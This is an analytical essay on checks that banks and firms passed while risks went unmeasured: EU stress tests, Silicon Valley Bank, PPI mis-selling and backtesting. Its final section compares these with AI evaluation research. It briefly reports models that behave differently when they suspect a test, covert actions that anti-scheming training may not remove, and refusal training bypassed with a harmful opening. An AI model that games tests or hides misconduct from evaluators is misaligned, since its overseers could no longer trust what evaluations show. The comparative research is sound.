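By the spring of 2010, investors doubted whether Greece, Ireland and Portugal could repay their debts, and European banks held large amounts of these governments' bonds. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated a stress test of 91 banks that together held 65% of the EU's banking assets. The test's scenario combined a second recession with a jump in governments' borrowing costs. To pass, a bank had to keep Tier 1 capital, the better-quality part of its capital, equal to at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets. According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), seven banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion.

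The test treated government bonds differently depending on where a bank recorded them. Bonds that a bank expects to trade go in its trading book at market prices, while those it plans to keep usually go in its banking book. In the trading book, the test cut the value of Greek bonds by 23.1%, Portuguese by 14.1%, Irish by 12.8% and German by 4.7%. It made no such cut in the banking book, because it assumed that no government would default and that a bank that kept its bonds would therefore get its money back. The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests* reports that the vice-president of the European Central Bank said testing a default would have been "self-contradictory". European governments had just created a rescue fund to prevent one.

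Blundell-Wignall and Slovik report in *EU banks and sovereign debt exposures* that banks kept about 83% of their government bonds in the banking book. They estimated that applying the same cuts in bond values to both the trading book and the banking book would have raised the loss from €26 billion to €165 billion, or from 2% to more than 14% of the banks' Tier 1 capital.

Blundell-Wignall and Slovik thought it was reasonable to rule out a default during the two years of the test, since the rescue fund could cover the weakest countries' needs for that long. But many of the bonds ran for longer. And if a bank fails, somebody has to sell its banking book at market prices, whatever the bank had planned. The test was supposed to find out whether a bank would survive, but it valued these bonds on the assumption that the bank would.

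### How Allied Irish Banks passed

Allied Irish Banks (AIB) began the harshest scenario with a Tier 1 ratio of 7.0% and ended it at 6.5%, with a surplus of €352 million. AIB (2010) disclosed that the bank held €4.1 billion of Irish government debt, all in the banking book. A 12.8% cut in the value of that debt would have cost the bank about €530 million, enough to turn the surplus into a shortfall.

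Bad loans were a much bigger problem. AIB started with €8.5 billion of Tier 1 capital. In the adverse scenario, before the extra shock to government debt, it earned €0.9 billion and lost €9.8 billion on loans, which should have made its capital negative. Yet it reported €5.3 billion. Most of the difference was probably capital that AIB had not raised yet, because the test counted plans that banks had announced before July 2010, and the Irish authorities had told AIB in March to find €7.4 billion. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Press Releases July-December 2010* (2010) stated that AIB and Bank of Ireland needed no capital beyond the March requirement. AIB's pass therefore meant that its plan would be enough if AIB carried it out and the estimate of loan losses was right.

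The estimate was too low. A state agency was buying the banks' property loans at a discount. The March requirement assumed that later batches would need the same discount as the first, but they needed a larger one. In September the central bank told AIB to raise another €3 billion, according to an official statement published by ForexLive.

From mid-2010, investors also increasingly took their money out of Irish banks when deposits and bonds matured, even though the government guaranteed both, according to *The Financial Measures Programme Report* (Central Bank of Ireland, 2011). The European test had not covered liquidity, meaning a bank's ability to pay out cash when people ask for it. In November, Ireland agreed to a rescue from the EU and the International Monetary Fund that earmarked €35 billion for its banks, ForexLive reports.

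The central bank then ran a much tougher test. It hired the investment firm BlackRock to estimate losses from loan data, and assumed that house prices would fall by 17.4% in 2011 and 18.8% in 2012. The calculation for four banks went as follows:

1. The banks had €13.3 billion of capital and €9.9 billion already set aside for bad loans. Expected profits of €3.9 billion and other adjustments of €3.5 billion brought the total to €30.6 billion.
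2. They would lose €27.7 billion on loans and €13.2 billion on assets they had to sell in order to shrink. That left them €10.3 billion below zero.
3. They needed €8.4 billion to meet a 6% requirement, so the shortfall was €18.7 billion.
4. The central bank added a buffer of €5.3 billion, for a total of €24 billion.

AIB's share was €13.3 billion and Bank of Ireland's was €5.2 billion. The 2010 test was less wrong than these figures imply, because the new one used a harsher scenario, covered three years and included the cost of forced sales. But the Central Bank of Ireland had also corrected two weaknesses by getting an outside estimate of loan losses and setting each bank targets for relying less on short-term borrowing.

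### Dexia's 10.4%

The European Banking Authority, a new EU agency, took over from CEBS and ran the 2011 test. The pass mark was now 5%, but on a stricter measure, core Tier 1, which consists mostly of common equity. Its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) covers 90 banks, 20 of which would have failed based on their balance sheets at the end of 2010. The agency also counted about €50 billion of capital that banks raised by the end of April 2011, which reduced the number of failures to eight. The new capital was a real improvement, even though the scenario was incomplete.

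The agency had also noticed the gap in the treatment of government bonds. Banks now had to set money aside for bonds in the banking book, based on each government's credit rating. For the lowest rating short of default, the agency suggested a 36.15% probability of default and a 40% loss if default occurred, which gives an expected loss of about 14.5%. A stress test would normally measure the loss if the government does default, which the agency itself assumed to be 40%. In March 2012 private investors gave up more than half the face value of their Greek bonds.

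Dexia lent mainly to local governments. The European Banking Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* shows its core Tier 1 ratio falling from 12.1% to 10.4%, and only 11 of the 90 banks finished with a higher ratio. Dexia (2011) reported €17.0 billion of capital against €140.8 billion of risk-weighted assets. With those assets, a ratio of 10.4% would leave it about €7.6 billion above the pass mark.

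But Dexia depended on short-term loans from investors. *Dexia may be the spark that ignites Europe* (Benner, 2011) reported that by early October investors had become reluctant to renew these loans. In the test, a crisis made borrowing more expensive, but each bank's balance sheet stayed the same size, so lenders never refused to lend. The 10.4% could have accurately reflected Dexia's loan losses without showing this risk.

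European officials already knew about the weakness. As a condition of the help it received in the 2008 crisis, Dexia had promised to cut short-term funding from 30% of its balance sheet at the end of 2009 to at most 20% by the end of 2011. The European Banking Authority itself warned, in the report announcing the results, that a worsening debt crisis could make funding scarcer as well as more expensive.

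Belgium guaranteed emergency loans to Dexia that October, according to the European Commission. In December 2012 the Commission approved €5.5 billion of new capital for Dexia and an €85 billion guarantee for its borrowing, as Agence Europe's *Green light for Dexia resolution aid* (2013) reports.

| Bank and test | Pass mark | Projected ratio | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIB, 2010 | 6% | 6.5% | €13.3 billion capital requirement, March 2011 |
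| Bank of Ireland, 2010 | 6% | 7.1% | €5.2 billion capital requirement, March 2011 |
| Dexia, 2011 | 5% | 10.4% | Loss of funding, October 2011 |

Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports that a Commission spokesperson defended the 2011 test by pointing out that debt markets had deteriorated since July. This is a poor defence, because a stress test is supposed to cover conditions worse than today's. Andrea Enria, who chaired the European Banking Authority, was more candid, conceding in City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* that the test had not reassured markets, especially because of how it treated government debt. I think funding mattered at least as much in Dexia's case, though the two are connected, since lenders leave when they suspect losses that the accounts do not show.

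### Long bonds and nervous depositors at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors in California. Its bonds carried almost no risk of default. It failed through a combination of two other risks:

1. Start-ups raised huge sums in 2020 and 2021 and deposited much of the money at SVB, which tripled in size. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the federal limit of $250,000 per customer.
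2. SVB put much of the money into long-dated bonds with low fixed interest rates, while its depositors could withdraw at any time.
3. The Fed raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5% in February 2023. Old bonds lost value because new ones paid more. If new ten-year bonds pay 4%, a $100 bond paying 1.5% sells for only about $80.
4. SVB did not have to deduct these losses from its capital on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. By the end of 2022 they came to about $15 billion, and its total equity was about $16 billion.
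5. Start-ups began to run short of money and drew down their deposits. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital.
6. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more when regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

SVB could more easily have survived either risk alone. If depositors had stayed, it would have earned poor profits for years but recovered its money when the bonds matured. If interest rates had stayed low, it could have sold bonds at close to full price to pay departing depositors. The accounting rule was flawed in the same way as the European treatment of the banking book, because both relied on a bank never having to sell.

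### Tests and rules that did not apply

SVB failed before it had taken the Fed's stress test. Congress and the Fed had relaxed the rules for banks of its size in 2018 and 2019, and it was not due to take the test until 2024.

| Check | Did it apply to SVB? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capital ratios | Yes | Above the requirements |
| The bank's own liquidity stress tests | Yes | Repeated shortfalls in 2022 |
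| The Fed's stress test | Not until 2024 | None |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | No | Probable shortfall |
| International standard for interest-rate risk | No, the US never adopted it | Probable breach |

Taking the Fed's test earlier might not have helped. The severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 were deep recessions in which interest rates stayed low or fell. Old bonds lose value when rates rise, so these scenarios would have left out the loss that mattered most.

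Even a scenario with rising rates might have missed the problem. In his 2024 testimony to Congress, *Stress Testing: What's Inside the Black Box?*, the former Fed analyst Greg Feldberg cites a calculation by Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute. Covas found that such a scenario would not necessarily have required SVB to hold more capital, because higher interest income would have offset some of the fall in the value of its assets. Feldberg remarks that Covas may have been "talking his book" but had a point.

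The point holds only if depositors stay and accept low interest, and SVB's depositors did not. In 2011, some banks made a similar assumption when they projected that rising rates would increase their income without a matching increase in their funding costs. The European Banking Authority capped their projected interest income at the 2010 level.

The international standard for interest-rate risk is simpler. A supervisor estimates how much a change in rates would reduce the present value of a bank's assets minus that of its debts, and treats the bank as an outlier if the fall exceeds 15% of its Tier 1 capital. In annual reports that Feldberg cites, SVB estimated the fall from a two-point rise in rates at 22% for 2020 and 35% for 2021. These are percentages of a slightly different base from Tier 1 capital, but both are well above 15%. Ten-year Treasury yields rose by a little over two points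 in 2022, so SVB had published a fair approximation of its problem a year before it failed.

The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets to cover the cash it could lose in 30 days of stress. The Fed later estimated that under the rules in force before 2019, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. SVB would therefore probably have failed the requirement, but meeting it would not have been enough to survive the run. The requirement is based on up to 40% of a company's uninsured deposits leaving in a month, whereas SVB's customers tried to withdraw about 85% of all its deposits in two days. The rule might have helped mainly by changing SVB's earlier decisions. Feldberg concludes that SVB would probably have chosen different funding or different liquid assets if the rule had applied, and that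 this could have made a difference.

### Findings that supervisors did not enforce

The Fed's review of its own conduct, which Barr led and published in April 2023, found that examiners had noted weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 in how SVB managed interest-rate risk, but did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed before they did so. At that point it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings of various kinds, about three times the average for similar banks.

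The review says supervisors did not see how serious the weaknesses were and, when they did identify problems, did not make SVB fix them quickly enough. It attributes this partly to a policy change before Barr's time that led staff to think they needed more evidence before acting. Because the review was internal, outsiders may reasonably discount its account of who was responsible, but the list of open findings is hard to dismiss.

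When SVB's own model showed too much interest-rate risk, its managers assumed that deposits would stay longer. This lowered the estimated risk without changing the bank's bonds or deposits. The managers also removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose. German banks' estimates of default risk had also been too low in a way that benefited the banks, but SVB's managers changed their estimate to meet an internal limit that they themselves were supposed to enforce.

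### Several scenarios, or starting from failure

New scenarios would address only some of these failures. The European tests left out a government default and a loss of funding, which a better scenario could have included. SVB first needed to be covered by the test and the liquidity rule. Its supervisors also needed to act on the evidence they already had of its interest-rate risk, and another scenario would not have made them do so.

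When a stress test misses a weakness because of its scenario, the obvious remedy is to use several scenarios. Interest rates cannot rise and fall at the same time, so testing both risks takes at least two scenarios. Feldberg and colleagues at the Treasury recommended multiple scenarios about a decade before SVB failed. In 2018, Feldberg was also among those who asked the Fed to test interest-rate risk and the link between losses and funding.

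Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by two percentage points in a recession with low rates, four in a foreign debt crisis and six when rates rise sharply. A test with only the recession requires capital for a two-point fall. One proposal is to run three to five scenarios and average each bank's two worst results, which gives five points here. If the bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would need $6 billion more capital than under the recession-only test. Holding that extra capital is the main cost to banks, but they and the supervisors would also have to build and check more models. Because the requirement is an average, the bank would still be one point short if the worst scenario happened.

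Exploratory scenarios, like those Barr added at the Fed, avoid the argument over capital because no requirement depends on them. The Bank of England introduced them in 2015. Supervisors can use them to test more unusual risks, such as a cyberattack, as the European Central Bank did in 2024. But banks face less pressure to respond, and supervisors may publish only combined results, from which investors can learn little about any one bank.

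A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. For Dexia, the test would have started with the bank running out of cash, which could happen if lenders stopped renewing its short-term loans. For SVB, it could have started with the loss of all the bank's equity. SVB's annual report already showed how badly higher interest rates would hurt it, so the remaining step was to identify what might force it to sell its bonds. Because 94% of its deposits were uninsured, it should have been easy to see that mass withdrawals could do so.

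The European Central Bank designed its 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk along these lines, asking banks which events could lower their capital ratio by three percentage points. Because each bank chooses its own events, the answers are hard to compare, and a bank may choose events that look too unlikely to require any change. The exercise also does not show how much capital a bank should hold. Supervisors have to judge which events are plausible and then require the bank to address them, as they failed to do in time at SVB.

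## Outcomes testing in British conduct rules and in model validation

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had evidence of its weakness and acted too late. Something similar had happened in Britain with payment protection insurance (PPI), which lenders sold to millions of people who did not need it or could not claim on it. The regulator's undercover checks had found bad selling since 2005. After the financial crisis, the regulator promised to rely more on outcomes testing, which means checking what happened to customers, or how predictions turned out, as well as whether firms followed their procedures. Supervisors had applied a numerical version of outcomes testing to banks' risk models since 1996.

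### Insurance sold with the loan

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments after an accident, an illness or the loss of a job. The Competition Commission's *PPI* (2009) reported more than 12 million British policies and about £3.8 billion in annual premiums. Lenders sold nearly all the policies together with the credit, and borrowers rarely compared prices. According to The Independent, the Commission found that insurers generally paid out only 14% of PPI premiums in claims, compared with 54% for home insurance.

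In the single-premium version, the lender added the price of the whole policy to the loan at the start and charged interest on it. The Independent mentions £3,000 of insurance on a £7,500 loan. At 10% interest over five years, the borrower would pay about £3,820 for that cover. Many customers who repaid early got back less than a proportionate share of the premium, and some who were self-employed or already ill found they could not claim.

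Firms could do all this and still complete the paperwork. A salesperson giving advice was supposed to ask about the customer's circumstances, record them in a statement of "demands and needs" and hand over a summary of the policy and its price. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Payment protection insurance complaints* (2013) describes a sale from March 2008 in which the salesperson recorded that the customer would get six months' full pay and six months' half pay if she fell ill, and that she had about £160,000 of life cover and £500 a month of income protection. The salesperson still recommended a policy covering death, sickness and unemployment, and the firm later rejected her complaint. An inspector who only checked that the form existed and had no blanks would have passed the sale.

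### What the mystery shoppers heard

A mystery shopper poses as an ordinary customer, goes through a sale and records what the salesperson said. The regulator can then compare this with what a customer needed to know. If the shopper is convincing, the salesperson can't tell them from other customers, so the test measures normal selling.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's main financial regulator until 2013, ran 52 of these visits at 19 firms in 2005 and 114 at a smaller number of firms in 2007. The FSA's *The assessment and redress of Payment Protection Insurance complaints* (2010) reports that most visits in both exercises found at least one failing. This was good evidence of a widespread problem, but the visits could not show that an individual firm was treating its customers properly. The 2005 exercise averaged fewer than three visits per firm, and a firm that misled half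 its customers would have a one-in-eight chance of passing three visits.

By 2007 firms had improved in two of the five areas the Financial Services Authority was watching, according to its *FSA publishes latest findings on PPI* (2007). The vast majority now told customers that PPI was optional, and almost all single-premium policies came with a refund on cancellation. Firms had made little or no progress on explaining the cost, checking whether the customer could claim, or saying why a recommended policy suited them. A firm could make the first two improvements by adding a line to a script and changing a contract term, but the other three required better conversations with customers and probably meant fewer sales.

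The Financial Services Authority's *FSA update on its review of the sale of PPI* (2008) describes how the shoppers visited branches again a year later. Very few heard that the price would be added to the loan and attract interest, and only half heard about the main exclusions. Out-Law quotes the FSA as saying that firms relied on documents to explain costs and exclusions, even when selling face to face. The FSA's position was that a salesperson talking to a customer has to explain the important facts, or point to them and give the customer time to read, rather than just put them in writing.

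The outcome tests worked, but bad selling continued. By August 2010 the FSA had taken 24 enforcement actions over PPI and imposed fines totalling £12.6 million, about a third of one per cent of the premiums customers paid in 2007 alone. According to the parliamentary inquiry page *Financial services mis-selling*, the FSA later said that "stronger action sooner could have limited the growth of the problem".

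Redress cost far more than the fines, and far more than the FSA expected. In 2010 it estimated that its new rules on complaints would cost firms £0.8 billion to £1.3 billion over five years, and that its wider measures, mainly payments to customers who had not complained, would cost £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion. The ranges overlap, but even their upper ends add up to only £4.5 billion. Firms paid at least £22.2 billion between April 2011 and November 2015, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016). By April 2020 the total had passed £38 billion, or ten years of premiums at the 2007 rate. Firms paid redress in more than 80% of complaints from people who had held a policy, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *FCA publishes PPI complaints deadline final report*.

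### The regulator's account of its change

In March 2009 the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, published *The Turner Review*, an official account of the crisis and of what regulators should do next. Turner described the FSA's earlier philosophy as a belief that markets mostly correct themselves and that a firm's managers are best placed to judge its risks. On this view, customers needed transparent markets and firms with appropriate sales processes. Supervisors had therefore focused on whether systems and processes "were correctly defined" and had seldom challenged a firm's business model. Turner promised a shift to "key business outcomes and risks", mainly to keep banks safe.

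Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, applied the same idea to the treatment of customers in a speech that month. Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009) reproduces long extracts from it. Sants said the FSA would judge firms on the consequences of their actions rather than on compliance with any individual rule. To check how firms treated customers, he preferred mystery shopping and branch visits to detailed reviews of the figures firms prepare for their own managers, and called this a "switch to outcomes testing". In November, in *Intensive Supervision, delivering the best outcomes* (2009), Sants announced more mystery shopping and more testing of firms' models.

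The FSA's next annual report, for 2009/10, described the new approach as largely in place. According to Professional Adviser's *Sants says he leaves FSA an "improved" regulator*, Sants pointed to 46 fines worth more than £33 million. Fines measure what the regulator did and don't directly show whether customers were getting better products. RPC's *Damning criticism of the FSA* (2011) summarises a speech from that year in which Sants conceded that the FSA had relied too much on disclosure and had put more emphasis on firms' systems and controls than on the right outcome.

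### "Retrospective" standards

Firms objected that they could not know in advance what a good outcome was. In 2010 the FSA listed 15 common failings in PPI sales and told firms to use them when deciding complaints, including those about sales made years earlier. Many firms replied that the FSA had changed its idea of fair selling and was using broad principles to fill gaps in its detailed rules. They said nobody had explained what "clear, fair and not misleading" meant for sales made by phone or in a branch.

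The FSA answered that the principles had applied throughout, that it had criticised the same practices in reports since 2005, and that firms were responsible for understanding the rules they worked under. The banks' trade association took the FSA to court over the policy and lost in April 2011.

The FSA was clearly right about the worst practices. No bank needed a detailed rule to realise that customers should know they were paying interest on their insurance. But the firms' objection was reasonable for borderline practices. The FSA rewrote one of the failings on its list after accepting that, for most earlier sales, firms had not had to tell customers they could cancel without penalty during the first weeks. The FSA needed two consultations to settle the list, so a sales manager in 2005 could reasonably have been unsure about some of it. One firm also told the National Audit Office that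 firms had become more reluctant to launch products, because regulators might later decide that a product had been unsuitable for some buyers.

### Deciding old complaints a second time

In a file review, the regulator asks a firm for a set of files on real cases, decides each case itself from the evidence, and compares its decisions with the firm's. In 2012 the FSA collected PPI complaint files from 18 medium-sized firms, covering 957 sales. Its successor for consumer protection, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published the results.

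| | Six better firms | Twelve weaker firms |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected complaints where the regulator disagreed | 13 of 168 (8%) | 295 (59%) |
| Upheld complaints where it questioned the payment | 33 of 155 (21%) | 57 (43%) |

Reviewers listened to recordings as well as reading forms. In one call, a salesperson quoted a single monthly figure for the loan "including the cover", the customer said that was fine, and the call ended with no mention of what the policy excluded or how long it lasted. The firm had rejected this customer's complaint too. In other cases, complaint handlers treated documents that arrived after the sale as proof that the customer had known the price.

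Mystery shopping shows how a firm sells today but not what happens to the customer later. A file review can follow a real customer for years, but it depends on the firm's own records, which do not show that the seller failed to ask a question unless a recording was kept. The 2013 results also cover only complaint handling at the chosen firms, not PPI selling as a whole.

Complaint figures are the most obvious outcome measure, but a firm can manipulate them because it is the first to decide most complaints. A firm that wrongly rejects complaints will report fewer justified ones. The FCA fined Lloyds Banking Group £117 million in 2015 for its handling of PPI complaints. Lloyds had told staff to assume its sales processes had been sound unless they heard otherwise, so its check on results depended on trusting the procedure.

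Complaints also arrive late. PPI accounted for 51% of all complaints to financial firms in 2014, years after many of the sales. The National Audit Office points out that the FCA's data did not show when the alleged mis-selling took place, so a rise in complaints could mean that selling had got worse or that more people had learned about earlier mis-selling.

### What the Consumer Duty requires

In July 2023 the FCA introduced the Consumer Duty, under which a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". It covers how products are designed, whether the price is fair value, whether customers understand what they are buying, and what support they get afterwards. It applied first to products still on sale and a year later to those no longer sold.

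Firms have to monitor results in each of these areas and look for groups who do worse, such as customers in poor health or financial difficulty. Depending on the product, a firm might track claims, cancellations, complaints and waiting times, or test whether customers can explain a policy after reading about it. The board has to review the findings at least once a year and agree what to change. Under a rule like this, a company selling PPI would have had to explain why a product that paid out 14% of premiums in claims was fair value, even if nobody had complained.

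Firms can still respond to a duty about outcomes by adding procedure. In 2024 the FCA reviewed how large insurers were monitoring outcomes and found that many focused on whether staff had completed a process rather than on what customers got. In 2025 it dropped its expectation that each board appoint a "champion" for the Duty, and proposed letting insurers decide how often to review a product instead of requiring a review at least once a year. Both changes fit a regime that judges results, but the second also lets a firm wait longer before reviewing a bad product.

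### Counting the days when losses exceed the forecast

Testing is easier when a firm has made a numerical prediction. A bank that trades securities uses a model to estimate a daily loss limit, known as value at risk, which its losses should exceed on only 1% of days. Backtesting compares these forecasts with what happened. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should produce

250 × 1% = 2.5 breaches

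If losses stay within the limit on only 97% of days, the expected number is

250 × 3% = 7.5 breaches

In 1996, the Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors behind Basel II, set penalties based on these counts. A bank normally had to hold capital for trading risk of at least three times its average daily limit, and the multiplier rose with the number of breaches. The chances in the table assume that each day is independent of the others.

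| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if true coverage is 99% | Chance if it is 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The yellow zone exists because, by chance, an accurate model and an inaccurate one can produce the same number of breaches. An accurate model would almost never produce ten breaches, so in the red zone supervisors presume the model is wrong and require the bank to fix it.

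The multipliers in the yellow zone correct for a limit that is set too low. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the limit covers 98% of days. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a 98% limit lies 2.05 standard deviations from the average and a 99% limit lies 2.33 from it. The bank's limit is therefore too low by a factor of 2.33/2.05, or about 1.14, and the multiplier rises by the same factor, from 3 to 3.4.

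On the same assumption, a model with 97% coverage gives a limit 19% lower than it should. Given the probabilities in the table, its multiplier would average about 3.63, compared with 3.05 for an accurate model. Required capital would then average 3.63 × 0.81, or 2.94 times the correct limit, slightly below the accurate model's 3.05. The penalty removes most of what a bank would gain by understating its risk, but not all, so the supervisor's power to demand a better model matters too.

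Backtesting counts breaches and ignores their size. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash that has a one-in-500 chance of happening on any day. The trade earns a little money on most days and loses a very large amount if the crash happens. Because the daily chance of a crash is below 1%, the potential loss need not raise the daily limit. The expected number of breaches is 0.5 a year, there is a 61% chance of seeing none in a year, and a year with one ruinous loss still falls in the green zone. Stress scenarios are the usual complement to backtesting because they can include a disaster that has not yet happened.

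Trading models are also unusually easy to test. They make 250 forecasts a year, while a model that predicts a loan portfolio's yearly default rate makes one. The portfolio may contain thousands of borrowers, but they tend to default together in a recession, so the model's accuracy over several good years is little evidence of its accuracy in a bad one.

### The American guidance and its replacement

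In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models of every kind. Bankers know it by the Fed's reference, SR 11-7. It divided model validation into three activities: examining whether the theory and data made sense, monitoring whether the model still suited its use as products and markets changed, and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with actual outcomes.

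Backtesting was one form of outcomes analysis, and banks were to do it on a period that the developers had not used to build the model. For models that forecast years ahead, the guidance recommended early-warning measures that could show a problem soon after a bank started using them. If a bank kept adjusting a model, it was to compare both the original and the adjusted forecasts with the results, to see whether the adjustments helped. Regularly comparing forecasts with results would have exposed the outdated equations in the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

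On 17 April 2026 the agencies rescinded SR 11-7 and issued a shorter set of principles, which the Fed published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Outcomes analysis is still a feature of good validation, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). But the new text sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion of assets.

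The old text was guidance rather than law, so the legal change is modest, but the practical effect may be larger because a validator arguing with a profitable trading desk can no longer say that examiners will object. The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. They plan to ask for public comment on how banks use both.

### How much was new after 2008

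Much of the method was older than the crisis. The FSA was sending out mystery shoppers in 2005, and in May 2007 it gave firms until December 2008 to show that they were consistently treating customers fairly. Backtesting was more than a decade old. Even Sants defended the FSA's existing principles in a speech after the 2007 run on the bank Northern Rock, as *Sants stands by FSA principles-based approach* reports.

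The old habits did not disappear. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking was still calling for judgement to replace "mechanical data collection and box ticking", as Private Banker International reported. In 2016 consumer and industry representatives told the National Audit Office that the FCA relied too much on detailed disclosure rules and too little on whether customers understood what they were buying. The auditors also found that the FCA, which judged firms by results, lacked good evidence on whether its own work was reducing mis-selling, though the law prevented them from seeing some of the FCA's information on individual firms. In May that year the Public Accounts Committee's *Action needed now to protect taxpayers from further mis-selling* (2016) urged the FCA and the Treasury to find out how much mis-selling was still happening.

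The clearest change was that bad results cost firms more. The National Audit Office concluded that higher fines and redress had substantially reduced firms' incentive to mis-sell, and most of the firms that answered its questions said they had changed how they rewarded staff. The duty to measure outcomes came 14 years after Sants announced the switch. Britain's shift was real but slow, and owed more to £38 billion of redress than to a new way of testing. American supervisors strengthened their expectations for models in 2011 and have since relaxed them.

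## What the cases share and where the comparison breaks down

In both fields, firms passed checks that covered only part of a risk, and the rest of the risk stayed large or unknown. The cases differ in what adapted to the check and whether anyone intended that adaptation.

| Case | Measured | Left unmeasured | What adapted | Intended? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude trained on honeypots | Misconduct in three honeypots | Misconduct elsewhere | The model, through training | No | A held-out audit |
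| Refusal training | Refusals at the start of an answer | What follows a harmful opening | The model, through training | No | Researchers supplying the opening |
| OpenAI's anti-scheming training | Covert actions in tests | Covert actions when the model suspects no test | Possibly the model | Unknown | Researchers editing its reasoning |
| Conduits | Assets on banks' books | Guarantees to investors | Banks | Yes, lawfully | Investors' flight |
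| Lehman Brothers | Leverage at quarter-end | Leverage on other days | Managers | Yes, and hidden | Bankruptcy |
| German banks' risk models | Banks' own estimates of default | Borrowers' actual risk | Banks' staff | Unclear | Two banks' estimates for one borrower |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Losses under old equations | Changed borrowers, new loans | The mortgage market | No | Government takeover |
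| Hedges in the Fed's tests | Losses in one kind of recession | Whether the hedges would last | Banks | Probably | Supervisors |
| AIB and Dexia | Capital in a recession | Government default, loss of funding | Nobody | Designers chose the limits | Investors' flight |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Capital ratios | Rising rates combined with a run | Managers, who changed an assumption | Partly | A run |
| PPI | Completed paperwork | Whether the policy suited the customer | Sales staff | Varied | Mystery shoppers, complaints |

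The damage is hard to predict from whether anyone meant to game the test. Nobody seems to have gamed the test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, yet their rescue required $187.5 billion. Some banks apparently bought hedges to suit the Fed's stress-test scenario, but no known loss followed.

Researchers found all three AI problems by experiment, whereas a failure or a rush of investors to withdraw their money exposed five of the eight financial problems. This difference may make AI look better than it is, because the AI cases come from published research, which leaves out problems that nobody has looked for. The table also leaves out checks that worked, so it can't show how often checks fail.

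### Five kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | In AI | In finance |
|---|---|---|
| A fix that does not generalise | Honeypot and refusal training | Hedges suited to the Fed's scenario |
| Behaviour that depends on recognising the test | Models that act differently when they suspect a test | No exact match |
| Risk moved outside the measured area or date | Plausible, with little evidence | Conduits, Lehman |
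| A test gone stale | Safety methods designed for chat | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| A finding without consequences | One debatable case | Silicon Valley Bank, PPI |

The European stress tests fit none of these neatly. Their designers left out government default and loss of funding from the start, so no bank had to move risks or adapt.

Of the ways to pass a check without lowering the risk, test recognition is the one most clearly specific to AI. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the Federal Reserve system but give their own views, write in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that it has no banking analogue. They are right that a bank doesn't have to recognise a test, but banks do behave differently where a measurement counts, as German banks did with their default estimates and Lehman did at the end of each quarter.

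The Evaluation Differential, which Vishwarupe and colleagues defined for AI, also applies to Lehman. Lehman's net leverage in May 2008 was 12.1 with Repo 105 and 13.9 without it. If 13.9 roughly describes an ordinary day, the differential is −1.8. Reporting daily averages can shrink that gap. An AI evaluator has a harder job, because nobody can list the situations that a model treats as tests.

However, evaluators can compare tests with real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes counting how often a model mentions being tested, both during safety evaluations and in deployment. A much higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they are contrived, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Souly and colleagues use records of their institute's own work with a coding assistant to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the simulated environment.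 If a task also makes a model suspicious in real use, the test can still be representative.

The evidence that safety measures move risk out of sight is much stronger in finance than in AI. Fukui (2026) argues in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that AI safety measures also shift risk to less visible places. He simulated groups of ten AI agents and told varying numbers of them to behave safely. As that number rose, an index of harmful group behaviour fell sharply in English but rose in Japanese. But the English and Japanese groups were separate, so the instructions had opposite effects in two settings rather than moving risk from one to the other. The Japanese result also depended on which model was used, and Fukui tested instructions rather than training.

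A powerful model that a company uses only internally would be a closer match to a conduit. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that companies often use their most capable models internally before release, while most regulation applies at release. A developer could therefore keep a risky model outside the checks, as banks used conduits to keep loans outside their capital ratios. Mehta does not show that any developer has kept a model internal for this reason.

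Tests and methods become outdated in both fields, as OFHEO's equations and Claude's chat-based safety training did. The categories behind a test can also become outdated. Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC until February 2025, gives an example in a Systemic Risk Centre note (2025). Before Silicon Valley Bank failed, supervisors sorted deposits into categories such as retail and wholesale, or core and non-core, but whether a deposit was insured mattered most in the run.

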